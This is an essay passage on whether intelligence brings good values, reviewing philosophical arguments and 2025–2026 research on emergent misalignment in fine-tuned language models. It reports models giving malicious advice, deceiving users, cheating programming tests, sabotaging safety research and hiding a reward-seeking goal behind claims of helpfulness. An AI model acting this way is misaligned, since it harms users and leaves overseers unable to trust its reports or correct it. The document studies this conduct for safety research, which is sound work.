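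The comparison with mathematics overlooks a difference in how mistakes are discovered. If an engineer gets her sums wrong, the bridge may fall down, so she has a reason to check them whatever she wants the bridge for. If the reversed program is wrong about the value of the villagers' lives, its forecasts are still accurate, including its forecast of how often its convoy will get stuck. Thinking harder might make its values more consistent, but they could already be fully consistent. A value-based critic has to say that some beliefs about value are evident to a mind that thinks clearly enough. That may be true, but the critic then has to explain why thinking clearly about everything else requires thinking clearly about value.

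Even if a machine discovers moral truths, it may not care about them. According to Häggström, intelligence would make a machine moral only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them acts on them. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

Internalism is the view that moral judgment necessarily brings motivation with it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, but only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Many internalists also limit the claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the machine may be neither.

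Dung argues that even the strongest internalism offers no protection. Suppose a superintelligent machine says that killing is wrong, writes excellent papers about ethics and then turns everybody into paperclips. An internalist will say that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, and was using the word "wrong" only as other people use it. But this is only a way of describing the machine, and doesn't stop it. Dung's reply is strong because internalists have long said the same about people who talk knowledgeably about morality but don't care about it, and have never claimed that such people can't exist.

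A critic could still argue that genuine moral judgment is an ability, and that a machine without it would not be superintelligent. Bostrom would accept that the machine lacks an ability. But even if we called it less intelligent for that reason, it would be no less powerful unless it needed moral judgment to predict or plan.

There may also be a middle case between a machine that can have any goal and one that must become good. Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that a machine that reflects on its goals might settle on one of a limited number of them, depending on where it started. Designers would then need to know which starting points lead to good goals.

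Discovering the moral truth would not necessarily save us either. Häggström notes that if the true morality requires only maximizing pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace humans with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. A value-based critic can accept this, because he claims that the machine would be right about value, not that it would be good for us.

### Clever Nazis and likely machines

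If intelligence usually improved people's goals, evil machines could be possible but unlikely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends roughly this view in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, and compares it to a brilliant person who cares only about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals, so he proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead of the orthogonality thesis.

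Aaronson thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, for instance by helping to end slavery. He also cites the Nazis. Some had doctorates and professorships, but he says most of these were second-rate scholars who resented better colleagues, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. The Allies had Szilard, Bohr, Fermi, Turing and many others, and he suggests the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted cleverer people.

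The Nazi case is weaker evidence than he makes it out to be. Many of the scientists who worked for the Allies were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the Nazis had driven them out. So their absence from the German side doesn't show that intelligence would have made them reject a regime that wanted them. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union. Armstrong's list of scientists who did or supported evil things includes Philipp Lenard, a Nazi who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's programme of biological experiments on prisoners.

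Aaronson's argument about education is stronger, but Humeans can say that education improves people's goals by correcting false beliefs and extending sympathy they already have. If a machine has no sympathy and its goal doesn't rest on a false belief, learning more about people may only make it better at achieving that goal.

He later became less confident. In a post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said that they had seen further ahead than he had and that he should change his views accordingly. He also announced a debate with Soares about the orthogonality thesis.

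Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect a connection. As Dung reports, he suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a machine that became generally intelligent would normally become responsive to morality too, and it might be hard to remove that responsiveness without damaging its other abilities. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. But the studies of psychopaths' moral judgments found only small differences from other people's, and impulsiveness may explain some of the psychopaths' failures.

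Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a machine needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. He finds some evidence against such a need in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. Engineers can train the same kind of system to pursue many different rewards. Some systems have become very good at collecting points in a video game by going round in circles, which was not what their designers wanted.

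He admits that this evidence is limited, because games are narrow and perhaps only some kinds of reward can produce the broad abilities a superintelligence would need. It is also unclear whether a system that learned another way would have a final goal at all.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but evolution has also produced cruelty and hatred of outsiders, so an intelligent being with evolved values need not be kind. Machines also don't evolve under the conditions that humans did, so the values that come with their intelligence could be quite different from ours.

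Other recent work draws on how existing systems behave. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve robots' behaviour, claims that its results challenge the orthogonality thesis. It suggests that machines naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. This may be a reason to expect fewer absurd misunderstandings, but it doesn't count against the possibility of an evil machine. Common sense is knowledge of what people mean and want, and the interrogator with the unposted letters knew that well.

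*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses similar evidence more cautiously. It argues that because language models, the systems behind chatbots, understand moral questions well, we can't assume that a superintelligent machine would have to be given goals so crude that it would misread them disastrously. This is a fair objection to the idea that a machine will destroy the world by taking an instruction too literally. But it doesn't address the danger of a machine that understands exactly what its designers meant and has some other goal. We need experiments to find out whether training tends to produce such machines.

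## Evidence from trained language models

Researchers have trained language models that give malicious advice, the first time largely by accident. Their experiments help test whether harmful aims come with false statements and bad arguments, as Putnam thought, and whether such aims make a system less capable.

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. After that, they or their customers can train it further on a small set of examples, a step called fine-tuning.

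### Six thousand pieces of bad code

*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes how, in early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for computer code. Every answer in the training examples contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model learned to write flawed code. But it also told the researchers that AIs should enslave humans, and when a prompt described being fed up with a husband, it suggested muffins with antifreeze. The group called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

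Before the extra training, GPT-4o almost never gave malicious answers. Afterwards, it gave them 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers less often, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it for code.

To test whether the model had simply lost its safeguards, the researchers compared it with "jailbroken" models, which had learned from fine-tuning not to refuse dangerous requests. When asked harmless questions, such as what it wished for, the model trained on bad code gave malicious answers much more often than the jailbroken models did. It also refused to supply a recipe for napalm, so it hadn't just become more willing to comply.

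In another comparison, the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. The answers contained flawed code as before, but the researchers found no wider misbehaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later revised this result in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), finding that GPT-4.1 trained on the same examples does give malicious answers if the question includes a cue from the training, such as a remark that the task is educational.

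The broadest test on recent models comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight freely available models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects the training had not covered. For 12 of the sets, they also trained models on good answers to the same requests, and those models hardly changed.

The table gives each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model misled people in 60 per cent of its answers before training and 76 per cent afterwards, the increase is 16 of a possible 40 points, or 40 per cent. Capability is the average score on three tests, which cover science questions, school mathematics and following instructions.

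| Model | All bad behaviour | Deception | Made-up facts | Capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.5% | 64.1% | 73.0% | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.6% | 44.6% | 40.6% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 40.8% | 32.0% | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.0% | 58.7% | 20.0% | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.7% | 58.3% | 27.1% | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.7% | 33.4% | 26.2% | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.9% | 42.5% | 0.1% | +0.3 |
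| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | +0.2 |

The two newest models changed least. For Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only some parts of a model, had little effect on its unusual design. They also found that training on the insecure code led to almost no malicious answers to Betley's eight original questions, though it made the models discriminate more. So emergent misalignment is real, but its size depends heavily on the model, the training examples and the questions.

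### A villain learned from human writing

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) propose an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from human writing, and that some of these are nasty. Fine-tuning the model to give bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

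"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" repeated Betley's result and found a stronger effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, to see what the bad advice had changed. One feature that had become more active responds most strongly to speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the models trained on bad advice made such answers rarer. The feature is therefore one of the causes of the behaviour.

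*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced malicious answers 62 per cent of the time, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice produced them at most 35 per cent of the time. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, but about four-fifths of the features the researchers chose because they looked relevant did not have it either.

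Owain Evans, who worked with Betley, says that nobody has fully explained yet why a model learns a whole bad character instead of one bad habit. He discussed one possible reason in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Human writing contains hardly anyone who is kind and honest about everything else but secretly sabotages Python code. A generally bad character is more familiar, so a model learns that character more easily. A commenter on the forum post *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* suggested another reason. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to distinguish them from other questions, and training penalises it heavily when it fails. A model that always gives bad advice doesn't have to make that distinction, so it avoids the penalty.

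If the character is already there before fine-tuning, the model should show traces of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer particular questions afterward. This fits the persona account, although other explanations could also account for the result.

But there may be more than one bad character. Several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found most influential concern sarcasm, not malice. Another forum post, *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment*, compares six misaligned models and reports that training on bad medical advice and training on malicious or profane language changed the models' internal activity in almost unrelated ways.

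Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the source of the features. The passages that activated these features most were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on the passages did not reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form or phrasing of the examples apparently matters as well as their content.

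### Whether the lies come from the malice

Betley's misaligned models became less truthful. Dubiński and colleagues report that these models scored 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, lower than the original model. The test uses common misconceptions to elicit false answers. But a low score could mean either that a model is lying or that it is mistaken.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tried to separate the two. They asked a model a factual question neutrally, then again in a situation that gave it a motive to lie, such as having to sell a product it had identified as harmful. On one part of the test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.3 for honesty after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. On another part, training on insecure code reduced the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it. *Frontier AI Risk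 Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports more dishonesty and deception in every model it tested with this kind of training.

These models often contradicted what they had treated as true a moment earlier. They resemble the minister who invents a conspiracy more than the town councillor who believes that a minority is poisoning the wells. This is a fault, but a different one from the distorted view of the world that Putnam expected.

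The results for Gemma-4-31B also make it doubtful that malice produces the deception. Its deception rose by 42.5 per cent of the possible increase, but its dangerous advice by only 3.2 per cent, and it made up hardly any more facts than before. (All the models had already scored as deceptive on 46 to 70 per cent of the relevant items before the training, so the rise in percentage points was smaller than the table might suggest.)

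The training examples are a more likely source of the lies. Bad medical advice is false, and code with a hidden flaw misleads the person who asked for it. A model trained on either has seen thousands of examples of an assistant misleading people. To test whether malice alone leads to falsehood, researchers would have to make a model more malicious without giving it examples of falsehood.

Wang and colleagues came close to doing this when they strengthened the toxic persona directly. GPT-4o then recommended more illegal acts but didn't make more factual errors. A feature connected with sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. So harmful advice and factual errors can occur separately, even within one model.

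In human writing, harmful aims and false claims often go together. Villains in novels lie, and real persecutors publish propaganda. Evans's group fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography, including his taste in soup and music. The examples contained no politics, but the model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and express his political views. If such a model repeated his claims about a Jewish conspiracy, this would show that it associates Hitler with those claims, as does anyone who has read about him, but not that a mind with Hitler's aims had to believe them.

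### Excuses in the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether models trained to behave badly also reason poorly. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B to carry out harmful requests. They then gave it a list of principles that required it to consider the risks, and asked it to reason before answering. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them to justify doing so. In one case, it reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help combat racism.

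According to Howe and Carroll, Chua and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on harmful answers similarly played down dangerous actions in their reasoning.

This looks like the moral disengagement that Bandura found in people, but it supports Putnam less than it seems to, because Howe and Carroll got the same result with aims that harm nobody. They rewarded some models for recommending a smaller payment now over a larger one later, and others for the reverse. When they asked each model to follow principles that favoured the opposite choice, it gave strained arguments for the choice it had learned. The bad arguments therefore came from a conflict between training and instructions, and a harmful aim was only one way to create that conflict.

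In most of the experiments, Howe and Carroll told the model to work through each principle in turn, which also encouraged justification. When they told it only to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. They used another language model to rate the reasoning. One of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings by hand and agreed to within one point on a five-point scale in 46 cases.

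An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), found that reasoning almost never led a model to abandon harmful behaviour it had learned from users' approval. Some of the reasoning was paternalistic, but in rare instances the models wrote down plainly harmful motives and did not claim to be acting for the user's good. If we take what they wrote at face value, these cases resemble the Nazi who makes no excuses. They are too rare for us to learn much about him from them, but they show that training a model towards harm doesn't always produce an excuse.

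### What permission changes

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks, for example by writing a program that stopped before the tests ran. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. But when the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but did not develop the other bad behaviour.

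Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and by the end of training it was cheating almost every time. They then tested, among other things, whether it would frame a human colleague to gain influence. In five training runs without permission to cheat, its overall score for bad behaviour was between 0.25 and 0.36. With permission, its scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested, so the finding may not hold for every model.

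Permitting cheating during training can also reduce it later. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a Qwen 2 model trained entirely on dishonest solutions cheated less afterwards if its training instructions had asked for such solutions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

The persona account can explain these results. If a model infers from its own behaviour what kind of character it is playing, then behaviour it has permission for is no longer evidence that the character is bad. Similarly, nobody would conclude that a locksmith steals or lies because he opens a stranger's door at her request, even if a burglar would open it the same way.

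But getting a model to say that cheating is fine isn't enough to break the connection between cheating and other wrongdoing. Before teaching some models to cheat, Jose and Stastny trained them on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. These models then spoke well of cheating and defended it when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, they behaved worse than the models that had not seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

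Permission may also only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with permission behaved well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembled the original permission, sometimes even when the prompt had the opposite meaning.

### Bad behaviour and capability

If bad behaviour made models much less capable, people would have less to fear from it. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of training on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They trained some models on answers written in the voice of an evil character, and others on incorrect advice. The evil character left scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, almost unchanged, while the incorrect advice lowered them. So false content damaged what the models knew, but a bad character did not. (The models trained on incorrect advice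 showed almost no malice, unlike those of Wang and colleagues, partly perhaps because the tests and models differed.)

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary examples mixed with bad medical advice, with one bad example for every five ordinary ones. The model's rate of deception was 26.3 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent after training on the ordinary examples alone. It did as well in programming as before and very slightly better in mathematics, but lost 2.5 points on a test of difficult science questions.

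In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability. Ministral-3-14B, which behaved worst, lost 6.7 points, so incompetence may explain part of its bad behaviour. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but behaved only about as badly as Gemma-3-12B, which lost nothing.

These results support the version of the orthogonality thesis that says bad aims and intelligence can go together, at least for systems as capable as these. They don't show that superintelligence is compatible with every possible goal, or that a machine with bad goals is as easy to build as one with good goals. The experiments also don't test Peter Railton's suggestion that a system normally learns to respond to moral features while it learns about everything else, because the models had acquired most of their abilities before anyone trained them to behave badly.

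They do count against his further suggestion that removing this responsiveness might damage a system's other abilities, but only if the training really removed it. A model that recommends harmful things may need a good sense of what is harmful, as the interrogator with the unposted letters did.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together from human writing and so by default choose answers that are both correct and good. That may be true of a model that nobody has tampered with. But human writing contains bad values as well as good ones, and the fine-tuning experiments show that a few thousand examples can change which values a model expresses while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

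### Whether these models have goals

"Goal" is too strong a word for what most of these models learned. The model trained on insecure code usually answers normally, even on the questions that bring out its worst behaviour. Evans told Quanta Magazine that such models are "not coherent". The blogger thezvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, observed that they seem to say whatever would sound most evil at the moment, which he contrasted with strategic evil. An agent that wanted to enslave humanity would not give helpful advice four times out of five unless it was hiding its plans, and these models state theirs openly when asked.

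These models' behaviour can also depend on trivial details. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, one-fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When they asked how to make a quick buck, the model gave no malicious answers, but when they asked how to make one in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent of its answers were malicious. Someone who wanted to harm people for its own sake would do so whether or not the question mentioned the maritime industry.

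The behaviour can also disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues removed almost all of it from the model trained on insecure code by training that model on 120 examples of good code. It therefore seems more accurate to say that these models learned a character or disposition than a goal. People with a cruel disposition often have cruel goals, but a disposition can also be only a readiness to say cruel things.

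The cheating models at Anthropic are better candidates for having a goal. Evans described one that was asked about its goals. In its private reasoning, it wrote that it really wanted as much reward as possible and that humans wouldn't like this. It then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. Telling a lie to please the listener looks much more like choosing a means to an end than praising Hitler at random does. Another time, the model tried to sabotage safety research while working on real code.

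Even so, what the model wrote about its goal may have been part of playing a character. Stronger evidence that a model has a goal would be that it pursued the same end in many different situations, changed its methods when they failed, and gave up other rewards for it. Karl would easily pass that test, but the model trained on insecure code would not.
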